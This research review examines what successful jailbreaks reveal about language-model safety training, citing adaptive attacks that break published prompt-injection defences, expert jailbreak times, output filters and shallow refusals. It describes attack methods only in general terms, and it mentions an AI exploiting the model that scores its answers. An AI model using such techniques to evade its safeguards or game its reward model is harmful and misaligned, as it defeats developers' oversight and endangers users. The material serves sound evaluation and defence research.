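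*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training increases this resemblance, so models that are already fairly robust should gain the most from extra reasoning. Reasoning would then add to the effect of good training but could not replace it.

### Defences that had faced only weak attacks

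The effort measured in all these cases depends on how good the attack was. The image defence that failed once Nicholas Carlini reversed the direction of the search was never hard to break. It had looked robust only because the test was faulty.

Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of twelve published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in a document or web page to make an assistant act against its user's wishes. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computation, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

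The original tests had usually used either a fixed collection of old attack prompts or a standard search with a small budget. Both measure how well a defence stops attackers who know nothing about it. Two of the defences, for instance, were designed to keep an assistant focused on the user's request, one by marking out trusted text and the other by repeating the request. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online competition found 443 successful attacks on them.

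Another defence used a prompt that its developers had optimised to block harmful requests, partly by testing it on previously generated attacks. Two adaptive methods succeeded against it 98% and 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring program.

Finding a good attack is harder for language models than for images. A gradient search that takes little compute breaks most image defences more effectively than any person could, so testers have a strong standard method to start from. Automated searches for jailbreaks are slow and unreliable by comparison. One well-known gradient search evaluates the model about 256,000 times to produce a single short string, and skilled people still routinely beat such methods. In the competition, which had over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those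 where the fixed attacks had never worked. A low success rate for an automated attack on a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low success rate for the standard attacks on an image classifier.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources and asked only whether each defence would hold, not how little effort a successful attack could take. In their view, a defence that falls to a few days of computing on ordinary chips isn't hard to break in the way an encrypted file is. That is a fair standard for security, but a defence that lengthened an attack from minutes to days would still stop many people. The defences that only changed the prompt don't seem to have achieved even this much, because the same kinds of attack worked with and without them.

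### Expert hours against the leading models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many prohibited requests without redesign for each one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one.

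Part of the difference is that the expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one. Once someone publishes a method, others only need to copy it, until the developer blocks it.

The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not have distinguished them. The effort required differed greatly, even among recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with openly available weights were 15 times easier to compromise. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak because the model answered them.

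More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. Howe and colleagues similarly found that in much smaller models, adversarial training gave dependable protection but greater size did not.

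The figures for 2026 come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking the final version.

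Three months later, the institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI fixed the reported weaknesses as testing went on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the testers found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's technical skill intact. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

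These times don't directly measure how much effort a criminal would need. The testers were specialists, and for GPT-5.6 they could read the exact policy, follow the reasoning of the program that checks replies, and see immediately how it had classified each attempt. An ordinary user has none of these advantages and risks losing the account after repeated suspicious requests. On the other hand, a universal jailbreak can be reused. If it takes six hours to develop and then works on a thousand requests, the development time is about 22 seconds per request.

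OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak the searches found initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI adapted its safeguards. The zero result applies only to that jailbreak, and people with more information about the safeguards were still finding working jailbreaks in hours.

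### The model and the filters around it

Those hours measure how hard it is to break a whole service, including the programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the reply. In two of the three versions, other classifiers also monitor the model's activations and can pause a reply midway. An attacker has to get past the model's own refusals and then past these filters.

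Under the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 completed 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks when the filters' blocking was switched off, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, it completed 10.0% under the jailbreak. The attack had overcome almost all of the model's own resistance, but the filters still prevented it from completing most of the tasks. Someone who saw only the 10.0% figure might wrongly credit GPT-5.6's post-training with robustness against this attack.

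In biology, experts who kept trying could make GPT-5.5 give answers it should have refused, but a separate classifier caught the most serious cases. Filters also miss some cases. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's filters flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

A service can become better protected while its model becomes slightly worse at refusing. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 launched with the company's most robust safeguards yet. But when tested without filters on severe biological requests, the main version of GPT-5.6 responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. The new model also refused far fewer harmless biology questions, so OpenAI may have accepted the small drop in safe responses in exchange for this larger gain.

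Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the filters that a hosted service would apply. An attacker can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, for little money and without any jailbreak. So even with the filters gone, open-weight models don't give a clean measure of how well refusals withstand prompts.

OpenAI put more work into the model's own resistance for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the main version of GPT-5.6. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average against Astra and between two and three against GPT-5.6. But real attackers learn from their failures, and this kind of test, which uses existing jailbreaks, made many of the defences studied by Nasr and colleagues look stronger than they were.

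OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that internal and external testers also found it significantly more robust than GPT-5.6. The overview gives no figure for expert time to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

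## What does a successful jailbreak show about post-training?

When somebody jailbreaks a model, its developers want to know whether they trained it badly or whether any model would have failed. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 LessWrong forum post, attributes jailbreaks to the training. Inner misalignment means that training rewarded the right behaviour, but the model learned something else that happened to produce that behaviour during training. Alignment by default is the view that a capable model will pick up human values fairly easily because they appear throughout the text it learns from.

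### From jailbreaks to inner misalignment

The argument covers only clear cases, such as a request for a nerve-agent recipe. The writer says the model must know that answering is wrong, since it has read most of the internet. The training signal was also correct, because nobody labelled such a recipe a good answer. AI companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks, yet people keep finding them, often by changing only a request's wording, language or format. Anyone who understood the rule against helping with serious harm would recognise the request in any of these forms. The writer concludes that the models learned narrow cues that accompanied refusals in training, and that these cues stop working when the request looks different.

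If alignment happened by default, this rule should have been easy to learn. It is simple, the training text is full of it, and skilled researchers have spent years reinforcing it. If models do not reliably learn even this rule, there is less reason to expect them to learn subtler values without special effort. But if developers finally stopped jailbreaks after years of trial and error, that would probably be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

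Companies also lose customers when a model refuses harmless requests, which weakens the premise about incentives. Some jailbreaks may therefore persist because stopping them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. OpenAI appears to have made this trade-off with GPT-5.6.

In a footnote, the post rejects the objection that jailbreaks show only a general lack of robustness, arguing that this doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

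But a refusal takes at least two steps. The model has to recognize that a request is harmful and then turn that recognition into a refusal. Training shapes both steps, and an attack can defeat either, so a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply. The footnote therefore gives good reason to think the failure isn't one of knowledge, but the link between knowledge and refusal could still lack robustness in the ordinary sense.

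### Fooled, or playing someone else

Several commenters on the post accepted that jailbreaks are a problem but disagreed about what they reveal. One compared a jailbroken model to the boy in the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys an alien planet because adults have told him it is a simulation. He does something terrible, but he may still have good values.

Another commenter replied that the comparison fails because most jailbreaks do not work by making the model believe something false. We would call a person unethical if talk alone persuaded them to commit a murder they knew was wrong. Optimised nonsense, in particular, contains nothing that could justify an answer.

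Many handwritten jailbreaks do rely on a false story, however, in which answering would be harmless or even kind. A third commenter argues that a model that believes such a story is gullible rather than bad, since its decision would have been reasonable if the story were true. The commenter adds that these stories could work only on a model that responds to moral reasons, so their success is some evidence that the model has learned a moral system.

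That last step is doubtful. The model may have learned only that people tend to get help after giving an excuse, in which case any excuse might work. An experimenter could test this by comparing stories that would justify answering if true with equally sad or urgent stories that wouldn't. The first kind should work much more often on a model that weighs moral reasons. If both kinds worked equally well, the model would be reacting to the style of an excuse.

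The same commenter raises a different objection to calling the whole model misaligned. A language model can write in the voice of many different characters, and post-training makes one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. Some jailbreaks make the model write as another character. The assistant might still have good values, but it would no longer be the one answering. On this view, asking whether a language model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed, because the answer depends on which character is meant.

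In a reply defending the post's conclusion, Andreoletti points out that users interact with the whole model, whichever character is answering. He divides alignment by default into two predictions, that (1) developers can easily train a well-behaved character and (2) they can easily make it dominant, even under realistic attack. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agreed that the usual character is not stable enough under attack.

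People also disagree about whose wishes matter. Under *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it*, another post about how people use the word "misalignment", one commenter suggests that a jailbroken model may be aligned with its user but misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. A reply compares the model to image software used against its maker's wishes, which nobody would call misaligned. The comparison fits a system that only carries out instructions better than one trained to judge which instructions to follow.

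### How much one break should count

These replies concern what a jailbreak means, but a tester also needs to know how much to learn from one. Suppose that shallow post-training teaches a model to react to surface cues, while deep post-training teaches it the intended rule. A tester who cannot see which kind a model received can attack it and apply Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{shallow}\mid\text{break})}{P(\text{deep}\mid\text{break})}=\frac{P(\text{shallow})}{P(\text{deep})}\times\frac{P(\text{break}\mid\text{shallow})}{P(\text{break}\mid\text{deep})}.$$

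The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the tester began by thinking the two kinds of training equally likely.

| Attack | Breaks shallow training | Breaks deep training | Ratio | Chance of shallow training after a break | Chance of shallow training after a failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy optimisation | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 17% |
| Plain rewording | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |

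As before, the tester learns almost nothing when heavy optimisation breaks the model. If plain rewording breaks it, shallow training becomes four times as likely as deep training. It is good news if the model withstands heavy optimisation, but with these numbers that happens in only 3% of tests.

The number of attempts matters as much as the kind of attack. Suppose each rewording has a 5% chance of breaking a shallowly trained model and a 0.5% chance of breaking a deeply trained one. A success on the first attempt is then 10 times as likely with the shallowly trained model. But the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is almost 100% for the shallowly trained model and about 92% for the deeply trained one, a ratio of only about 1.09. Enough plain rewordings therefore amount to an optimised attack. Reports of jailbreaks often leave out the failed attempts, which makes them hard to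 interpret even when the successful prompt looks simple.

The ratio would be exactly 1 if every model were certain to break. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited Wolf and colleagues' theorem as proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but retracted the claim after rereading the paper.

In the discussion of *eliciting bad contexts*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says that enough optimisation can make even a well-aligned model misbehave. He says this makes it hard to know how to use attacks, or the institute's own attack teams, to look for misalignment.

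### Attacks on cognition and failures to generalise

In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau suggests distinguishing cognition attacks from generalisation attacks. A cognition attack combines normally useful parts of a particular model's internal machinery in a way that makes them malfunction. A generalisation attack exploits a situation for which training never settled what the model should do. Pfau's example is a user who asks for help building a bomb because somebody has threatened to kill them if they don't. Training on ordinary questions and answers may not teach a model how to respond to that.

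The distinction doesn't depend on whether an attacker can see the model's weights. A gradient search might find a plausible story that the training failed to cover, and someone typing prompts by hand might stumble on a malfunction. Pfau expects that adding ordinary training data will steadily reduce failures to generalise, but is less sure that it would help against attacks on cognition.

If a developer rewords each prompt before the model reads it, many attacks on cognition should fail because they depend on exact tokens, but a misleading story would still work because its meaning stays the same. Rewording a jailbreak is therefore a rough test of whether it depends on its exact wording. A commenter on the LessWrong post reports that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective, even if it reads like an ordinary story. If so, many jailbreaks that look like failures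 to generalise also depend partly on their exact wording.

Some jailbreaks are hard to classify. Pfau counts encoded requests as attacks on cognition, whereas the LessWrong writer lists them among the simple tricks that show a model hasn't learned the rule. A model may decode such a request well enough to answer it without noticing that it is harmful. One could call that a malfunction, or blame training that taught the model to recognise harm only in plain text. In either case, better post-training might prevent it.

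Pfau's distinction explains why plain rewording has the higher ratio in the invented example. Deep training is supposed to teach a rule that covers new wordings, so a failure on a new wording is evidence against deep training. But it isn't supposed to make a network immune to every harmful combination of tokens. The distinction doesn't determine the sizes of the ratios, and the value of 1.04 assumes that good post-training hardly helps against an optimised attack.

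### Similar refusals, different resistance

That assumption failed in an experiment by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They attacked openly available chat models with Zou and colleagues' gradient search for jailbreak strings. Some of the models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Others had also gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two or more answers.

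On ordinary harmful requests, several of the fine-tuned models were almost as safe as the preference-optimised ones. After 100 steps of search, however, the attack had raised the share of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points for most of the fine-tuned models, but not at all for Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B, two of the preference-optimised models. Strings optimised directly against Llama 2 13B Chat for up to 24 hours each raised its share of harmful replies by only 4 points on average.

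An especially useful comparison is between two models trained from the same base model, Llama 2 7B. Meta turned one copy into a chat model using preference optimisation and extensive testing by people trying to break it. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned another copy to imitate that chat model's answers. Their copy learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests, but the attack broke it within the first few steps. Since both models had the same pretraining, the difference in robustness must have come from their later training.

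Preference optimisation itself may not explain Llama 2's resistance. Meade and colleagues also trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by fine-tuning and the other by a form of preference optimisation. The attack broke both equally fast. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small or the data insufficient. Meta's testing may have contributed more to Llama 2's resistance than the training method did.

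A longer search or a longer string might still have broken Llama 2 7B, which Geiping and colleagues could force to write an arbitrary number. But the likelihood ratio depends on the difference at 100 steps. An optimised attack with a limited budget can distinguish between kinds of post-training, even if an unlimited attack would break them all.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

A known weakness of post-training is that it may change little beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens. The post-trained model has learned to begin with a refusal, but if an attacker gets it past the opening, it continues much as the base model would.

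*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A base model tends to continue a long enough opening in the same way, so training has little to correct later in the reply. When a model gives the right next token a probability $p$, the usual training step raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a base model gives only 5% to the first word of a refusal, but 99% to the right next word once most of the refusal is written. The increase is then proportional to 0.95 at the start and 0.01 later on. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, both supervised fine-tuning and a common form of preference optimisation mainly change the early tokens. It suggests training models to break off a harmful reply at any point.

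Other ways of training do reach deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measures how much less likely training has made each token $y_t$ of an unsafe reply,

$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{P_0(y_t)}{P_1(y_t)},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability that the model without safety training gives to the token, given the request and the reply so far, and $P_1$ is the same probability for the model with safety training. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a method that presents the safety examples in stages. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with the new method. The new method also gave better protection against attacks that bypass the opening of the reply. Even the baseline had some effect deep into the reply, so "a few tokens deep" describes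 where most of the effect lies, not all of it.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) finds the effect elsewhere, in models that assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. Training changed these models' behaviour mostly during the assessment and around the decision. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although training had also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant. The safety of such a model no longer depends on a refusal in its first few words, but it still depends heavily on the decision.

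A jailbreak that works only because a model's refusal behavior doesn't extend past the first few tokens is strong evidence about post-training, since the same attack would often fail against a model without that fault. Developers can reduce the fault by changing the training, so it isn't an unavoidable property of learned functions.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also bears on the claim that models still represent a rule while breaking it. It reports that a model often starts to refuse when a developer interrupts its harmful reply with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear classifier could also detect harmfulness in the model's activations at that marker, and the signal grew stronger as the harmful reply went on.

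The LessWrong writer could take this as support, because the information was present while the model was breaking the rule. But the finding doesn't show that the model wanted to break it, since the model could still refuse when reminded whose turn it was. This looks more like a failure to act on the information than indifference to it, though without the reminder the reply would have caused the same harm either way.

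### What the pretraining run contributes

If post-training fully determined which jailbreaks work, models with the same post-training would fail on the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples.

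Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, after correcting for the randomness of sampling. In the table, a prompt that "reliably breaks" a model succeeds at least nine times in ten, and a template is a jailbreak that an attacker can wrap around many different requests.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation between their failure rates | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | The best template for one is also the best for the other |
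|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same pretraining data, but a different run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | not reported |

Starting from a different pretraining run greatly changed which prompts a model failed on, even when the data were the same. Changing the data as well made little further difference. A model's failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify its pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. Even repeating a run with the same random starting point and data order produced a model that failed on noticeably different prompts.

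Whether a particular prompt succeeds is therefore partly an accident of pretraining. A prompt that breaks one company's model but not another's is poor evidence that the second company has better safety training. This dependence on pretraining fits the superposition account, in which pretraining creates much of the interference that an attack can exploit, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. It also agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that optimised strings often failed to transfer between models, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

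How often a model breaks is separate from which prompts break it. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate, the particular run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the range for pretraining data is 12% to 70%. They also don't measure how much post-training matters as a whole, because all the models received the same kind.

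Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different safety examples on one collection of pretraining data. Models from the same pretraining run again resembled each other more closely than models from different runs, by almost exactly the same margin. The effect of the pretraining run therefore doesn't depend on one set of safety examples, but we can't tell from this result how much choosing better examples would reduce successful jailbreaks.

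The program that judged the replies missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, while a check of its labels suggested about 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand and found the same pattern. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger. Until somebody checks, the safest way to compare two post-training methods is to apply both to the same base model, as Meade and colleagues did with Llama 2 7B, and preferably to repeat this with several base models.

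### Training for broader values

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse certain requests. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding broader traits, such as honesty, fairness and care about risks, would make good behaviour persist under pressure. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded these traits, then compared the resulting model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation.

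The researchers put pressure on both models by telling them to play a character, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health tests, where a higher score means better behaviour.

| Character | Usual training | Training with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Character that gives harmful mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
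| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.251 points and the score of the model trained on beneficial traits by 0.119, less than half as much. The careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the second model had not simply become harder to steer. Even if a jailbreak brings out a different character, the failure can still be evidence about the post-training, because post-training affected how firmly the model kept its usual character.

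The reward, and not just the new conversations, improved the model's ordinary behaviour. The model improved on seven of ten representative tests without a hostile character when it was trained with the beneficial-trait reward. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, it did not improve significantly on any of them.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.26 points less than its comparison model on broader tests of alignment, and 0.07 points less on the medical tests. But the comparison model had not been through the reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

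Two harmful characters written in advance test a model less severely than an attacker who keeps searching until something works. The experiment shows that post-training can make a model more resistant to plain instructions to behave badly, but not that it would help much against an optimised prompt. The researchers also say that more work is needed to find out what made the model more resistant.

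Post-training can also reduce jailbreaks directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, including on a test the agents had not used. The AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, says the jailbreak experiments used the model Phi-4. A jailbreak benchmark is a weaker test than an attacker who adapts to the new training, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke existing defences.

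### A worry about all learned values

Some people who think every learned system is vulnerable see this as a cause for worry rather than an excuse for jailbreaks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an imagined AI system that uses a learned function to judge whether an action is good. Even if the function is right about almost all ordinary actions, using it to guide an enormous search is unsafe, because the search may settle on the rare actions the function misjudges.

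A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the function wrongly rates one bad plan in a billion as excellent, and one plan in ten billion really is excellent. A search through a trillion plans will find about 1,000 bad plans rated excellent and about 100 good ones. A system that chooses randomly among these top-rated plans will pick a bad one about 91% of the time, even though the function is almost never wrong about an ordinary plan.

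Because adversarial vulnerability is general, a jailbreak is weaker evidence that one developer trained a model worse than another could have. But that vulnerability gives no reason to trust either model's values under a powerful search. If both kinds of post-training fail at least 95% of the time, a tester can't tell them apart because both are bad.

How serious the vulnerability is depends on whether developers can remove it. Alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed this in a 2018 exchange that the post quotes. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that a large enough model with enough data could become robust through adversarial training.

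The writer cautiously sides with Christiano, at least on images, because the changes that fooled Gaziv and colleagues' adversarially trained networks often fooled people too. The networks had apparently become more similar to human vision, including in some of its mistakes.

A commenter on the post doubts that this would carry over to values. Adversarial training needs a definition of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the attacked inputs. Developers can assume that a photograph of a cat should still be labelled "cat" after a slight change to its pixels. They have no similar rule for how much a plan can change before it stops being good, and a powerful AI system looking for plans might consider almost any plan. Asking people to judge every plan would be slow, and the plans might exploit weaknesses in human judgement as well.

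Another commenter is more hopeful because larger vision models have become more like people in one respect. When an object's shape and texture conflict, people classify it by shape about 96% of the time. A vision model with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, far more than earlier models. The first commenter replies that scale may not be the only cause, and that this progress took many years. If the first very powerful AI systems learned slightly wrong values, a solution ten years later might not help.

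The danger of a vulnerability also depends on who is searching for it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes a main AI system from the helper models that developers use to train or supervise it, such as a model that scores its answers. A main system with good values isn't necessarily dangerous if outsiders can exploit it, especially if it can find and repair its own weaknesses. The FAR.AI team worries more about vulnerable helpers, because the main system may learn to exploit them during training. A jailbreak affects the conversations in which somebody uses it, but a system that learns to exploit the model scoring its answers carries what it learned into every later conversation.

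## How can knowledge and behaviour be compared fairly?

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with known jailbreak techniques. The techniques mostly failed when used individually. One succeeded 14.3% of the time on its own, while a combination succeeded 71.4% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that safety training generalises less broadly than a model's capabilities.

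Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether good values generalise as well as skill. Some argue that a model's factual mistakes have consequences that correct them, such as code that fails because of a wrong calculation, but that nothing similar corrects mistaken values. Others reply that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so good values should generalise at least as well.

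The experiment measured only the model's behaviour. Shida and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as fraud and malware, and tested whether the model would comply. They asked no factual questions under the same attack, so their results don't show how much the attack would have reduced the model's knowledge.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers seem to have counted categories. The two success rates equal one category in seven and five in seven, and the paper lists them beside those counts. If six successes fell at random among fourteen trials, a split at least this favourable to the combination would occur about 5% of the time.

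Shida and colleagues think the combined prompts work by giving the model so much to do that it fails to follow its safety rules. But an overloaded model might also get worse at arithmetic or recalling facts. They could have checked this by putting ordinary questions inside the prompts that stopped the model from refusing.

Successful jailbreaks show that a model's refusal can fail while its skill survives, since a useful answer to a harmful request takes skill. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 did almost as well on cybersecurity tasks under a jailbreak as without one. But these results don't show that skill is harder to break than refusal, because attackers look for prompts that break only refusal and discard those that break both. Testing that would require an equally hard search for prompts that break skill.

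### Performance and competence

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare the minds of adults, infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains how they separate what a creature knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

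A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee sign language, but he learned far fewer words than a child with similar experience and never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends similar care when comparing people with image classifiers. Experimenters can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to suit each.

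Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between knowledge and behaviour to language models. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

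Testing a model's knowledge with plain questions but its refusals with adversarial attacks creates the same kind of mismatch. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, in which critics examine a machine's performance sceptically but hardly question the human performance they compare it to. Someone who studies only jailbreaks can make a similar mistake by assuming that a model's knowledge is more reliable than anyone has shown.

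Good performance can mislead as well. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating. A model that refuses requests because they contain certain words would also pass an ordinary safety test without having learned the rule. A fair comparison therefore can't rely on ordinary inputs alone.

### A matched design

Experimenters could run a matched comparison on a single model, without the filters that a commercial service adds. They would give the model a set of factual questions and a set of harmful requests, repeating each one several times to see how often it fails without any pressure.

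They would then test both sets under a natural shift, such as a new language or style, chosen without looking at the model's answers. Finally, they would let an attacker search for the most damaging version of each question and request, with the same model access, number of queries and limit on added text for both. A reworded question would have to keep its true answer, and a reworded request would have to remain harmful. The attacker would not be allowed to tell the model to answer falsely.

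Both halves would also need the same rule for success. For example, an attack might count as successful only if the model gives a false answer, or real help with the harmful request, in at least five of ten trials.

Suppose the results were as follows. The scores are invented.

| | Ordinary inputs | Natural shift | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (correct answers) | 95% | 90% | 20% |
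| Behaviour (correct refusals) | 98% | 80% | 5% |

When both are tested under attack, knowledge scores 20 and behaviour scores 5, a gap of 15 points. If knowledge were tested with reworded questions instead, it would score 90 and the gap would grow to 85 points, 70 of which would come from testing the two under different pressure.

A better measure is the extra loss of behaviour. Write $K_0$ and $B_0$ for the scores for knowledge and behaviour on ordinary inputs, and $K_c$ and $B_c$ for the scores under condition $c$. The extra loss is

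$$(B_0-B_c)-(K_0-K_c).$$

The difference is $18-5=13$ points under natural shift and $93-75=18$ points under attack. Behaviour is still more fragile than knowledge in this example, but by much less than 85 points.

Shida and colleagues make a claim about generalisation, so the result under natural shift bears on it most directly. A score under attack also depends on how well the attacker searched. If a real experiment produced these numbers, it would support their claim, because refusal scores fall by 18 points under natural shift and knowledge scores by only 5.

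The experiment would need more than 70 questions and 70 requests. At that size, the 13-point extra loss would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true difference could be zero. With 200 of each, the margin would be about 8 points.

The experimenters should also try each successful prompt on the other half of the test. If a prompt that breaks refusals also makes the model get facts wrong, it probably disrupts the model in general. If the model still gets the facts right, the weakness is more specific to refusal.

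### The cost of breaking each

The extra loss depends on the strength of the attack. If a stronger attack reduced both scores to zero, the extra loss would be $98-95=3$ points, the difference between the starting scores. This would be true even if refusals had failed after ten queries and the factual answers only after ten thousand. A very weak attack would leave both scores near their starting values, so the extra loss would again be small.

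Percentage points are also hard to compare near 0% or 100%. In the example, the attack lowers the odds of a correct refusal from 49:1 to about 1:19, a factor of 931. It lowers the odds of a correct answer from 19:1 to 1:4, a factor of 76. These factors differ far more than the losses of 93 and 75 points, although both measures describe the same results.

Experimenters can avoid much of this by measuring how much effort it takes to break half of the items the model originally got right. If this takes 400 queries per item for knowledge and 50 for behaviour, behaviour is eight times easier to break. An attacker allowed more queries might eventually reduce both scores to zero, but those two figures would stay the same.

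Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation needed to break refusals in this way, counting the arithmetic operations an attack used before half of the harmful requests succeeded. The table shows two of their attacks on three sizes of the chat model Qwen2.5. Success rates are for up to ten steps, and operation counts are in trillions.

| Model size (parameters) | Template attack: success | Template attack: cost | Gradient search: success | Gradient search: cost |
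|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

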